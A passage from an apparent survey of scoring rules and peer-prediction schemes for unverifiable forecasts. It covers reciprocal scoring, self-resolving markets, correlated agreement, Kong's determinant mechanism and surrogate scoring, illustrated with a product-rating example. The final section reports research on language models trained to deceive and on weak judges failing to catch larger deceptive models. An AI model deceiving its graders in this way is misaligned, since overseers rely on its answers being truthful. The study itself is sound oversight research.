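Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analyse this pull for agents who want their actions to match both the facts and everyone else's actions. In a forecasting version of their model, the unknown quantity $\theta$ might be next year's deaths from a disease, and all its values seem equally likely before any evidence arrives. Everyone then sees a public estimate $z$, and forecaster $i$ also sees a private estimate $x_i$. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same variance, so her best guess at $\theta$ is $(x_i+z)/2$.

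Let a share $r$ of her score depend on the average report $\bar a$, and the rest on the outcome. If she reports $a_i$, her score is

$$-(1-r)(a_i-\theta)^2-r(a_i-\bar a)^2,$$

and her best report is $(1-r)E_i[\theta]+rE_i[\bar a]$, where $E_i$ is her expectation. Now suppose that everybody gives weight $w$ to the private estimate and $1-w$ to the public one. With many forecasters the private errors cancel out, so $\bar a=w\theta+(1-w)z$. She expects this to be $w(x_i+z)/2+(1-w)z$. If we insert that into her best report, her private estimate gets the weight $(1-r)/2+rw/2$. In equilibrium this must equal $w$, which gives

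$$w=\frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

| Share of the score that depends on the others' average | Weight on private estimate | Weight on public estimate | Report if the public estimate is 100,000 and the private one 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 130,000 |
| Half | 1/3 | 2/3 | 120,000 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 100,000 |

A forecaster's private estimate has weight 1/2 in her own best guess, 1/4 in her guess at the others' average guess, and 1/8 in her guess at what the others expect of one another. The public estimate doesn't lose weight like this because everyone has the same one. When the score depends only on the others' forecasts, forecasters could also settle on any other number they all know, such as zero.

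Suppose the public estimate is 60,000 too low. The average of many honest reports is 30,000 too low, because they all include the same error. If half the score depends on the others' reports, the average is 40,000 too low. In both cases, a payer who knows the public estimate and the weights can calculate the true value. If the whole score depends on the others' reports, the average is 60,000 too low and contains no private evidence, so the payer can't recover the true value from it.

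### Forecasting what a peer saw

The pull comes from scoring the forecaster against another forecaster's report. Suppose the payer instead scores her against the other's private estimate $x_j$, which is $\theta$ plus an unrelated error. She then expects the target to be $(x_i+z)/2$, her honest guess at $\theta$. Unlike the report, the private estimate doesn't change when the other forecaster starts to think about what everyone else will say.

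The peer-prediction method and the Bayesian truth serum both use a target of this kind. If a disappointed buyer forecasts 0.54 for another buyer's experience, the payer can calculate from this that she gives type H a probability of 0.21.

*Collective Revelation* (Goel, Reeves and Pennock, 2009) extends the idea to forecasters with different amounts of evidence. Its example is estimating the share of men among a university's students. Each forecaster gives an estimate, then says how she would revise it after a hypothetical sample. Suppose the common prior makes every share equally likely. If a forecaster says two thirds, and would lower this to one third after seeing six more students, all women, she must have already met four students, three of them men. Somebody who had met forty would revise her estimate much less. The payer works out each forecaster's tally of men and women in this way,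 and pays her according to how well her beliefs predict the others' tallies.

With three or more forecasters, honesty is a strict equilibrium, and the payer can combine everyone's evidence into a single estimate. But the payer must know the common prior, and the forecasters' evidence must not overlap. Goel and colleagues call independent evidence by far their most stringent assumption. In their example, Alice and Bob each see two of three coins. If both honestly report one head and one tail, the three coins could be two heads and a tail or two tails and a head.

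Experts on a pandemic or a war have mostly read the same papers, and they don't have tallies that a payer could score. The payer may only be able to compare each forecast with other forecasts.

### Two teams that predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, accept that target and try to make the other forecasts as good as possible.

1. The payer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
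2. The members of each team share their research and discuss the question, and each member states a forecast.
3. The payer takes the median forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median.

Karger and colleagues expect honest forecasts even when the whole prize depends on other people's forecasts, as in the last row of the table. In their example, three people estimate the number of pandemic deaths over the next century and win only if they all agree. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everybody to 500 million, only that answer remains. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, makes the same argument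 using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because it stands out. If all the forecasters expect the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer stands out.

The example assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same number, so nobody has private evidence to hold back. Karger and colleagues also have a formal model in which forecasters reach different numbers. Each forecaster gets a private signal, which is more precise the more effort she makes, and cares about both being right and winning the prize. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and a larger prize makes forecasters work harder.

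But this model has no public signal, and all values seem equally likely beforehand, so a forecaster's own signal is her best guess at both the truth and the others' average. If we add a public estimate as precise as hers, she gives her own signal a weight of $w=(1-r)/(2-r)$, where $r$ is the weight of the prize relative to her wish to be right. A larger prize then makes her rely less on her own signal. It also gives her less reason to work, because she gains little from improving an estimate that she will mostly ignore.

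A group's consensus is usually more accurate than any one member, which is a more common defence of using it in place of the truth. But forecasters scored against the consensus can still gain by misreporting. In Morris and Shin's model, the average of many honest reports has half the expected squared error of a single report, but each forecaster does best to shift her report towards the public estimate because she can predict that the average will lean that way.

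Karger and colleagues use large teams to deal with private evidence. Suppose a forecaster has found an article in an obscure language and thinks each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. With 50 members, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so she should use it. This works if whoever finds the article convinces the rest of the team. If the finders keep it to themselves, about five out of 50 will know, and the median will hardly move. The argument also doesn't help with a forecaster who, like the optimistic rater, has the same facts as everyone else but judges them differently. She would say what she expects the others to say.

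### Does reciprocal scoring work?

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in New York. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained. In one group, the five forecasters closest to the outcomes each won $100. In a second group, the same prizes went to the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had been among the most accurate in an earlier tournament. In the control group, five people chosen at random each won $100.

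The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average error, so that lower numbers are better.

| Group | Number of people | Best guesses | Whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

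Both scored groups clearly beat the control group. For best guesses, the difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). When Karger and colleagues compared the whole range of forecasts, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the group scored on outcomes did better (p = 0.03). The two scored groups spent similar amounts of time and consulted about as many sources.

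This study is good evidence that people work harder when they are scored against a strong panel's forecasts. It doesn't test two teams that predict each other, because the panel members competed for prizes based on the outcomes and had no reason to guess what anyone else would say. The incentive to favour shared information could therefore affect the participants but not the panel. Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring, and wonders whether skilled forecasters would collude or hold back private information if they were scored against one another's forecasts.

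In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues scored two teams against each other's forecasts. About two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed one of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The word "immediately" matters because forecasters who hear only that a mask mandate will exist at some point may predict more deaths with it than without it, since governments tend to impose mandates when things are going badly.

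The two teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But both had studied the same published models, so they would also have agreed if each had followed the public evidence. Their joint forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, which the country passed long before the end of the year. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy.

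In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at 15%. Some professional or near-professional forecasters apparently shade their forecasts, though not by much.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of rare events, whose outcomes a payer might wait a very long time to see. Proxy scoring made these forecasts significantly more accurate than asking without an incentive, and did about as well as the quadratic rule applied to outcomes. Court and colleagues (2018) asked people to forecast Australian box-office revenues and paid them for being close to the median forecast. The forecasts beat random guessing, but the same people were much more accurate on other questions where the outcome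 determined their pay. Those other questions may have been easier.

### Markets that settle on their last forecast

If the last forecaster knows nearly everything the others know, her forecast is almost as good as the outcome for scoring them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) design a market around this observation in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has one private signal of her own, and states a probability.
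2. After every forecast, the market closes with a small probability $\alpha$.
3. The last forecast before closing, $f$, takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last $k$ forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for improving on the forecast before hers. If she changed it from $q$ to $y$, she gets

$$f\ln\frac{y}{q}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-q}.$$

This is the logarithmic rule averaged over the two outcomes, weighted by the probabilities in the last forecast. The payer can also run it as a market that looks ordinary, except that a share in "yes" pays the closing probability in euros instead of one euro or nothing.

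$k$ has to be large enough to remove two temptations. One is to report a forecast closer to the prior, which arises if the last forecaster doesn't know what the earlier one said. In the running example, a disappointed buyer believes 0.21. If she is scored against one other buyer's forecast, she expects that forecast to be 0.45. If it pools the experiences of ten other buyers, she expects 0.28, and with twenty, 0.23.

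In a single market the last forecaster sees the earlier reports, which removes this pull. An honest forecaster whom the others believe expects the final forecast to equal her own. But a forecaster may now want to mislead the others. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a forecaster's signal leads her to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the only person after her knows almost nothing. If she honestly reports 0.49, her logarithmic score is about −0.69. If she reports 0.99 instead, the next forecaster believes her and also reports about 0.99, which gives the first forecaster a score of about −0.06.

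The running example has a milder version of this. Suppose that the first buyer had a good experience and that the next buyer's forecast settles the market. The first buyer expects 0.048 if she honestly states 0.65, but 0.112 if she states 0.21, as she would after a bad experience. A bad experience is stronger evidence than a good one, so this lie makes the next buyer more confident, and confident forecasts that agree score well. If the market runs for two more buyers, honesty is slightly better, at 0.048 against 0.047. After ten more buyers, their experiences almost outweigh her lie, and she loses 0.29 by lying.

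Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium if $k$ exceeds a bound that depends on how informative the signals are. For the running example, their formula gives about 30, far more than the first buyer needed, because the same $k$ has to work for every forecast the market might reach. With $\alpha$ at 1/60, the market would attract 60 forecasters on average, and each would have about a 60% chance of receiving a score instead of the flat fee. The market closes at random because, if the forecasters knew who would be last, honesty would break down, starting with the last forecaster and working backward, as it can when buyers report one after another under the peer-prediction method.

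Public information also enters the market's forecast only once, through the opening forecast, and each forecaster then adds only what she alone knows. In a one-off survey, every forecaster includes the public estimate in her own report, so it is counted repeatedly in the average.

Scoring forecasters against one another's forecasts requires strong assumptions. The forecasters must be risk neutral and share a prior, and each must know that the others meet these conditions. Their signals must be independent given the outcome, which fails if several of them have read the same article. Each signal must also carry at least a minimum amount of information but not be close to conclusive. If later forecasters know nothing new, as may be the case for a question about the year 2100, the last forecast is no better a proxy for the outcome than the first.

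The optimistic rater violates the assumption about the prior, but in a long market her best report is still close to her actual belief of 0.71. If twenty buyers report after her and ignore her odd forecast, she expects the market to close at about 0.70, because she thinks their experiences will support her belief. The payer can't tell from her report that she was disappointed, but he is using this market to learn about the product, not about her.

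In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the same number, so nobody improves on the previous forecast, and all the scored forecasters except possibly the first earn nothing. A worse equilibrium arises if the payer tries to pay people sooner by scoring each person against the forecast made a fixed, even number of steps later. The forecasters could then alternate between 0 and 1, and each would be owed an infinite amount. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by scoring everyone against the last forecast.

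### Two experiments with self-resolving markets

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market, and they call testing it the most important next step. Researchers have run experiments with simpler versions, in which traders buy and sell shares that pay the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that such a market can work because the question itself is the only thing that stands out to every trader, so traders will take it at face value. Lehmann objects that a share whose value is only its own later price is a bubble, and that there is no other reason to expect accuracy.

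Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, compared a market that closed at a random time with an ordinary one. Participants traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn, and each saw the market price and private draws from the urn. The two kinds of market were almost equally accurate. But Lehmann notes that very few participants passed the comprehension check. If they thought they were in an ordinary market, the result shows little about how people trade when they understand that only the closing price counts.

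Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared an ordinary market with three other designs: one that closed at a random time, one that closed at a fixed time, and one that paid the average price weighted by trading volume. Lehmann reports that all three did slightly worse than the ordinary market. The experiment had only 78 participants. On yes-or-no questions, none of the three designs beat chance and the ordinary market barely did, so the traders may have had no useful information.

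### Questions about the distant future

These schemes would be most useful for forecasts of catastrophes, since a forecaster who correctly predicts the end of civilisation can't be rewarded afterwards. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes tournaments that score short-range forecasts on outcomes and use reciprocal scoring for questions that can't be settled. Forecasters would predict one another's judgements of long-range scenarios, of which questions are worth asking, and of which explanations are insightful.

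In a variant that doesn't ask for a consensus, Scoblic and colleagues (2021) identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school predicts. The payer then knows that he is buying knowledge of other people's opinions, and a forecaster can provide it without presenting it as her own view.

Proxy scores may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for paying them. Atanasov and colleagues (2023) combined proxy scores for open questions with ordinary scores for settled ones, using data from two past tournaments. According to Lehmann, the combination predicted people's final accuracy better than their track records did, especially when few questions had been settled. However, the proxy scores predicted final accuracy extremely well in one tournament and hardly at all in the other.

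## Using many similar questions in place of a known prior

Most of the schemes so far score one question at a time. If each buyer rates several similar products, the payer can compare how often two buyers' ratings match on the same product with how often they match on different products. The second figure shows how much agreement to expect from buyers who go only by the general frequencies, so the payer no longer needs to know the prior.

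Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) designed such a scheme in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* for online workers who check images for adult content and students who grade one another's assignments. Unlike restaurant guests, these raters must make an effort to form an opinion.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two buyers have each rated several products, and at least one product is on both lists.

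1. The payer picks a product that both buyers rated. If their reports match, each gets one euro.
2. The payer picks another product that the first buyer rated and a third one that the second buyer rated. If those two reports match, each loses one euro.
3. The payer arranges the draws so that each report counts once towards a bonus and once towards a deduction. The buyers don't know which products they share.

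| What the two buyers do | Chance of a match on the same product | Chance of a match on different products | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.08 |
| Both always say h | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says h | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Both swap the answers | 0.625 | 0.545 | 0.08 |

Honest buyers agree more often about the same product than about different products because a product's type affects both of their reports. The average payment is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.85-0.45)^2 = 0.08$, where each 0.5 is the probability of one type.

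A buyer who reports h earns a euro if her peer reports h about the same product and loses a euro if the peer reports h about another one. So she does best to report h if she thinks the peer is more likely to report h about this product than about the other. A disappointed ordinary buyer puts the chance at 0.54 for this product and 0.65 for the other, so she reports l.

The optimistic rater also says l after her bad experience, if she holds her prior of 0.9 for every product. She thinks the peer will say l about this product with probability 0.27 and about another one with probability 0.19, so she expects to gain about 0.08 by saying l and to lose as much by saying h. The peer-prediction method applied the same threshold of 0.63 to every buyer. Here each buyer's threshold is the probability she gives to the peer saying h about another product, which is 0.65 for an ordinary buyer and 0.81 for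 the optimistic rater. Witkowski and Parkes got the same comparison by asking each buyer for a forecast before and after the experience, but here nobody has to state a probability.

The scheme fails if she is optimistic about this manufacturer but regards the makers of the other products as average. She then expects the peer to say l with probability 0.27 for this product and 0.35 for the others, so she says h.

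To cover an effort worth one euro per product, the payer has to multiply the payments by more than 12.5. If no buyer may lose money, the payer also has to add the largest possible deduction. An honest buyer then averages about 13.50 euros per product, compared with 6.69 under the payment table that Jurca and Faltings computed for a known prior. The incentive also shrinks when the products hardly differ. If 99% of them are type H, an honest buyer earns only 0.0032 before the multiplication, and the multiplier has to exceed 300.

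Everyone always saying h is still an equilibrium, but it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, even if raters differ in ability and follow different rules on different tasks. They also show that it is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of reaching a trusted rater, meaning one who is sure to be honest and is right more than half the time. The payer doesn't have to know who the trusted raters are.

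### Answers that resemble each other

With more than two possible answers, this scheme can reward raters for reporting different answers as if they were the same. Suppose two graders mark essays as bad, weak or good. The table shows how much more often each pair of marks occurs on the same essay than on different essays.

| First grader's mark | Second grader: bad | Second grader: weak | Second grader: good |
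|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Weak | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Good | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

Honest graders earn 0.20, the sum of the diagonal. If both say "weak" whenever they think "bad", their reports also match in the two cells of +0.02, so they earn 0.24.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) proves that honesty is the best-paid strategy under plain agreement if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer. This condition is plausible when the question is whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but less so for grades, since a grader who gives an essay two out of five will often think that a colleague might give it three. The paper tests the condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with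 three possible marks, and for none with four or five.

The remedy, called correlated agreement, is to count two reports as a match whenever their cell in the table is positive, so "bad" and "weak" now match each other. Honest graders earn the sum of the positive cells, 0.24, and no other way of reporting can earn more. A grader who always gives the same mark earns zero whatever her colleague does, because each row and column of the table adds up to zero.

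In this example, a grader still loses nothing by reporting "weak" instead of "bad", because the two rows have the same pattern of signs. Shnayder and colleagues therefore guarantee only what they call informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and that ignoring the essay pays strictly less. About half of the 104 questions had two marks with identical sign patterns. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, for some patterns, no payment table of this kind can make honesty better than every alternative, even if the payer knows the exact numbers.

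The payer needs to know only the signs, and can learn them from the reports. He splits the essays in half, works out the signs from each half, and uses them to score the other half. Graders could distort the signs by lying, but even if they could choose the signs themselves, they couldn't earn more than honest graders do under the true signs. With finitely many essays the payer may get some signs wrong, so the guarantee is only approximate. The number of essays it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible marks.

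Rankings avoid part of this problem. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask each rater to rank a set of items and pay her for every pair another rater puts in the same order. Plain agreement works here because both orders of a pair are equally likely before anyone looks. In the running example, a buyer who liked product A and disliked product B thinks there is a 33% chance that another buyer had the same two experiences and a 15% chance that the other buyer had the opposite ones, so she ranks A first. The optimistic rater puts these chances at 22% and 13%, so she also ranks A first, provided she is equally optimistic about both products.

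Chen and colleagues assume that every rater is more likely to see two items in their true order than in the wrong one, though some raters may be more accurate than others. Honesty then gives each rater a better chance of reaching any given payment, so it is best even for a rater who dislikes risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* achieved this for ordinary multiple-choice reports, but according to Chen and colleagues, such strong guarantees can make payments a poorer measure of report quality. In their tests on simulated rankings and people's sushi preferences, payments for pairwise agreement tracked quality better than the other schemes they tried.

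### Multiplying two determinants

Correlated agreement requires the payer to know or learn which answers are positively correlated. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a payment formula that doesn't require this knowledge. It needs at least two agents, and at least twice as many shared questions as there are possible answers. With two possible answers, h and l, four shared products are enough.

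1. The payer splits the shared products into two groups of at least two.
2. For each group, he counts the products on which both said h ($a$), both said l ($d$), only the first said h ($b$), and only the second said h ($c$).
3. Each buyer receives $(a_1d_1-b_1c_1)(a_2d_2-b_2c_2)$.

Each bracket is the determinant of a two-by-two table of counts. On average, it is proportional to the same expression in probabilities,

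$$D = P(hh)\,P(ll) - P(hl)\,P(lh),$$

which is 0.04 in the running example and zero if the two buyers' reports are unrelated.

Now suppose a buyer says h with probability $x$ after a good experience and with probability $y$ after a bad one. Determinants multiply, so her way of reporting multiplies $D$ by $x-y$ and her average payment by $(x-y)^2$. An honest buyer has $x=1$ and $y=0$, which makes $(x-y)^2$ equal to 1, its largest possible value. A buyer who always says h gets zero. The other buyer's reporting multiplies her average payment by a similar factor, which she can't influence.

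Because $D$ appears twice, its sign doesn't matter. In Kong's illustration, two agents with opposite tastes answer eleven yes-or-no questions. Their determinants are −6 and −4, so each still receives the product, 24, and neither gains by imitating the other. The optimistic rater thinks $D$ is about 0.014 instead of 0.04, so she expects to earn less than the others expect to, but honesty is still best for her. Kong assumes only that each agent thinks the questions are alike, not that the agents have a common prior.

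Kong calls a scheme dominantly truthful if it meets two conditions. Honesty must maximize an agent's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. If she believes that at least one agent with related signals is honest, honesty must also earn her strictly more than any other strategy, except those that relabel the answers, such as always saying l for h and h for l. This guarantee is weaker than that of a dominant strategy under an ordinary scoring rule, because it assumes that each agent uses the same strategy for all the questions and that the agents don't communicate.

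The payments also show which raters are good. If the questions have true answers and the raters' errors are unrelated, a rater's average payment rises with how closely her reports track those answers. A teacher could therefore find the best graders in a class without marking any essays herself.

With few questions, the payments are mostly zero. With four products, honest buyers average 0.0064 euros. To make trying all four worthwhile at one euro each, the payer has to multiply the payments by more than 625. An honest buyer then wins about 625 euros one time in 36, loses about 625 one time in 47, and otherwise gets nothing.

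### How few questions are enough

Kong's formula belongs to a family that pays agents according to the "mutual information" between their reports, a number that is zero for unrelated reports and never rises when an agent distorts hers. The best-known such measure, Shannon's, contains a logarithm. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that, because of this, no payment based on a fixed number of questions can equal it exactly on average. If the payment depends on the answers to $k$ questions, its average is a sum of products of at most $k$ probabilities, and no such sum equals a logarithm. The square of $D$ is a sum of products of four probabilities, so four questions are enough.

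Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, studied whether any other measure needs fewer shared questions. They prove that the only such payment with three or fewer is zero. With four or five questions and two possible answers, Kong's measure and its multiples are the only ones. With six or more, there are others. They also found the formula that pays Kong's measure with the least random variation for any given number of yes-or-no questions.

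Dasgupta and Ghosh need fewer questions because they assume that raters are right more often than not, so agreement is a good sign. Aznag and colleagues require a scheme to work for every possible relation between the two agents' signals.

Each proper scoring rule also yields a measure that pays an agent according to how much her report improves the forecast of her peer's report. No fixed number of questions is enough to pay any of these measures exactly. But if the number can vary from case to case, the measure based on the quadratic rule needs fewer than three questions on average.

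### Correcting a noisy reference answer

The schemes above elicit signals. To elicit probabilities, a payer could use the quadratic rule with an unbiased proxy for the outcome, but Witkowski and colleagues had no sure way to build one from the forecasters' own reports. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) builds one from the answers to many similar questions.

Suppose the payer has a reference answer that is sometimes wrong. Let $e_1$ be the chance that it is "no" when the truth is "yes", and $e_0$ the chance that it is "yes" when the truth is "no". Let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be the payments of any strictly proper rule to a forecaster who states $q$, for the two possible truths. The surrogate rule pays

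$$R(q,\text{yes})=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1)-e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad R(q,\text{no})=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(q,0)-e_0\,S(q,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

If the truth is "yes", the reference answer is "yes" with probability $1-e_1$ and "no" with probability $e_1$. The terms with $S(q,0)$ cancel, and the average payment is

$$\frac{(1-e_1)(1-e_0)-e_1e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}\,S(q,1)=S(q,1).$$

If the truth is "no", the same calculation gives $S(q,0)$. The forecaster therefore expects what the proper rule would have paid her if the payer had known the truth, so she maximizes her expected payment by stating her belief.

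In the running example, suppose buyers state the probability that a product is of type H, and the reference answer is another buyer's experience. A product of type H disappoints 15% of its buyers and one of type L pleases 45%, so $e_1=0.15$ and $e_0=0.45$. The formula in effect replaces the outcome, normally 1 or 0, with 1.375 if the other buyer said h and −1.125 if she said l. These numbers average 1 for a product of type H and 0 for one of type L.

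A disappointed buyer's belief is 0.21. If she reports it, the quadratic version pays her 0.17 if the other buyer said h and 1.60 if the other buyer said l. Her expected payment is 0.83, the same as if the payer could observe the type. Scoring her against other people's forecasts would pull her report towards the common prior. The correction prevents this by removing the errors in the reference answer, so she doesn't have to anticipate them.

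The optimistic rater states 0.71, and would do so even if she were optimistic only about this manufacturer, because the correction doesn't use her prior. She only has to agree with the payer about how often the reference answer is wrong. As in the self-resolving market, the payer gets her honest forecast but can't tell from it that she was disappointed.

The payer has to estimate the two error rates from the reports, so he needs many questions. Liu and Chen (2018) assign each question to three agents in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version of the work. For example, suppose that 60% of the products are of type H. Then 69% of single reports are h, two buyers of the same product both say h 51% of the time, and three all say h 40% of the time. These three frequencies determine the three unknowns, namely the share of type H and the two error rates.

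However, the frequencies don't show which type is H and which is L. They would be the same if 40% of the products were of type H, and type H pleased 45% of buyers while type L pleased 85%. The payer therefore also needs to know whether "yes" is the true answer to more than half of the questions, which Liu and colleagues call one bit of information. For example, if the questions ask whether published studies will replicate, he needs to know only whether most of them will.

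The bit is useless if the share is exactly one half, as in the running example. The payer can then add some products whose type he knows, as Liu and Chen suggest.

With enough questions and agents, an agent does best by reporting honestly whatever strategies the others use, as long as each applies one strategy to all her questions. If the others distort their reports, the reference answer is wrong more often, and the estimated error rates change to match. But if their reports have nothing to do with the truth, the payer can't use them to score hers, because the two error rates add up to one and the formula divides by zero.

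The correction also makes the payments noisier. For the disappointed buyer, the standard deviation of a single payment is 0.71, compared with 0.23 if the payer could see the type. The payer therefore needs about nine times as many questions to measure her accuracy equally well. The noise grows without limit as the sum of the error rates approaches one.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 14 sets of human forecasts. Its scores, calculated from the forecasts alone, came closer to the forecasters' true accuracy than those of other schemes that don't use outcomes. Liu and Chen had earlier found that their version ranked people much as proper scores did on seven sets of human judgements, and approximated the average quadratic scores in a large forecasting competition. These results are good evidence that a payer can identify accurate forecasters this way, but they don't show whether the payments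 encourage honesty, because the researchers scored existing forecasts and didn't observe how people respond to the payments.

### Alike questions, one rule

The guarantees assume that the questions look alike to the agents beforehand. A batch of cameras from similar firms may satisfy this assumption, but a batch that mixes famous brands with unknown ones does not. If half the products are from famous brands, buyers can report h for all of those and l for the rest. Their reports then always match on the same product and match half the time on different products, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme each buyer earns 0.50 instead of 0.08 without trying any of the products.

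The order of the questions can serve the same purpose. If all buyers rate four products in the same order, they can agree to alternate between h and l. Under the determinant formula, each receives 1 euro, while honest buyers average 0.0064 euros. Kong therefore has the payer give each agent the questions in a separate random order. This also makes it reasonable to assume that an agent uses one rule throughout, since she can't tell the questions apart before she looks at them. For schemes like correlated agreement, Shnayder and colleagues prove that the random order is enough without that assumption, because an agent who varies her rule from question to question earns the same as if she always used the average of her rules.

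### Signals that cost nothing

Random order doesn't help if the questions differ in some visible way unrelated to what the payer wants to know. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raise this objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. A student grading an essay can see its length and spelling mistakes at a glance, and a reviewer can judge a restaurant by its decor or a film by its trailer. These easily seen features may have little to do with quality, but everyone sees the same thing, so people who report them agree more often than people who do the work of assessing quality.

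Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme that relies only on the agents' reports can rule this out, unless the payer knows how the signals are distributed. The payer can't tell from the reports which signal they are based on. Of any two signals that the scheme could elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. If that one takes no effort and the other does, every agent is better off when all of them report the one that takes no effort. Liu and colleagues accept the point and exclude such side information by assumption.

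The payer can remedy this by checking some reports against the truth, or against a trusted rater such as a teaching assistant. Gao and colleagues show that he needs fewer checks if he pays a flat fee for every unchecked report than if he combines the checks with peer prediction.

In a version of the running example, suppose trying a product costs a buyer one euro of effort, and the payer multiplies Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments by 100. When the payer checks a report, he compares the buyer with a trusted tester using the same formula. An honest buyer then expects 8 euros from a check, while one who bases the report on the product's name expects nothing.

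| Payment for unchecked reports | Share of reports the payer has to check | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 12.5% | Honesty is best whatever the others do |
| Agreement with other buyers | 86% | Honesty pays better than going by the name, if all buyers do the same |

With the flat fee, a buyer tries the product if the chance of a check times 8 euros exceeds her effort of one euro. With peer prediction, buyers who all base their reports on the product's name earn 50 euros for each unchecked report. Honest buyers earn 7 euros after subtracting their effort, so the payer has to check more than 86% of the reports for honest buyers to earn more.

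This also explains why Dasgupta and Ghosh needed only a tiny chance of a trusted rater. In their model, agents who make no effort can only report at random and earn nothing, so a small reward for tracking the truth is enough to change their behavior. It may not be enough for agents who already earn 50 euros by judging by the name alone, because they could lose that money by switching.

Gao and colleagues hold peer prediction to a demanding standard, that honesty be the best-paid equilibrium for everyone. Raters who don't know each other may never settle on basing their reports on the number of letters in a product's name. But many players in the Halloween experiment found the best-paid equilibrium without talking, and an essay's length is a more obvious basis for coordination than most.

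Doubling the payments halves the number of checks the payer needs. A teacher who rewards students with grades can do this at no expense, and Gao and colleagues assume rewards of this kind. They report that a system of checks with flat rewards worked well over three years in a large university class. A payer who uses money may find checks less attractive, and Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed for the right incentives. Peer prediction keeps its main advantage where no trusted rater could exist, such as when only the patient knows whether she felt dizzy.

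Gao and colleagues describe a compromise by de Alfaro and colleagues that places students in a tree. The staff check only the top layer, and each lower layer is checked against the one above it. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but the students have to know which layer they are in.

### Language models that predict one another

Instead of learning the prior from many questions, a payer could get it from a language model. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), several models answer the same question. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of the second model's answer before and after reading the first model's answer. The first model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and on questions from 85 domains. They also retrained an 8-billion-parameter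 model that had been trained to deceive, using 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Under the usual alternative, in which one model grades another's answers directly, the grades were worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of its judge. The peer-prediction scores still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

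Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all the models have a common prior and the experts state their probabilities honestly. If the priors differ within limits, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. Neither result shows that training will lead a model to the honest equilibrium. In the training experiment, the four participants were copies of a single model, so they were likely to share habits and mistakes. An answer based on a shared mistake also helps the expert predict the other answers, much as lazy graders can agree by scoring essays on length.
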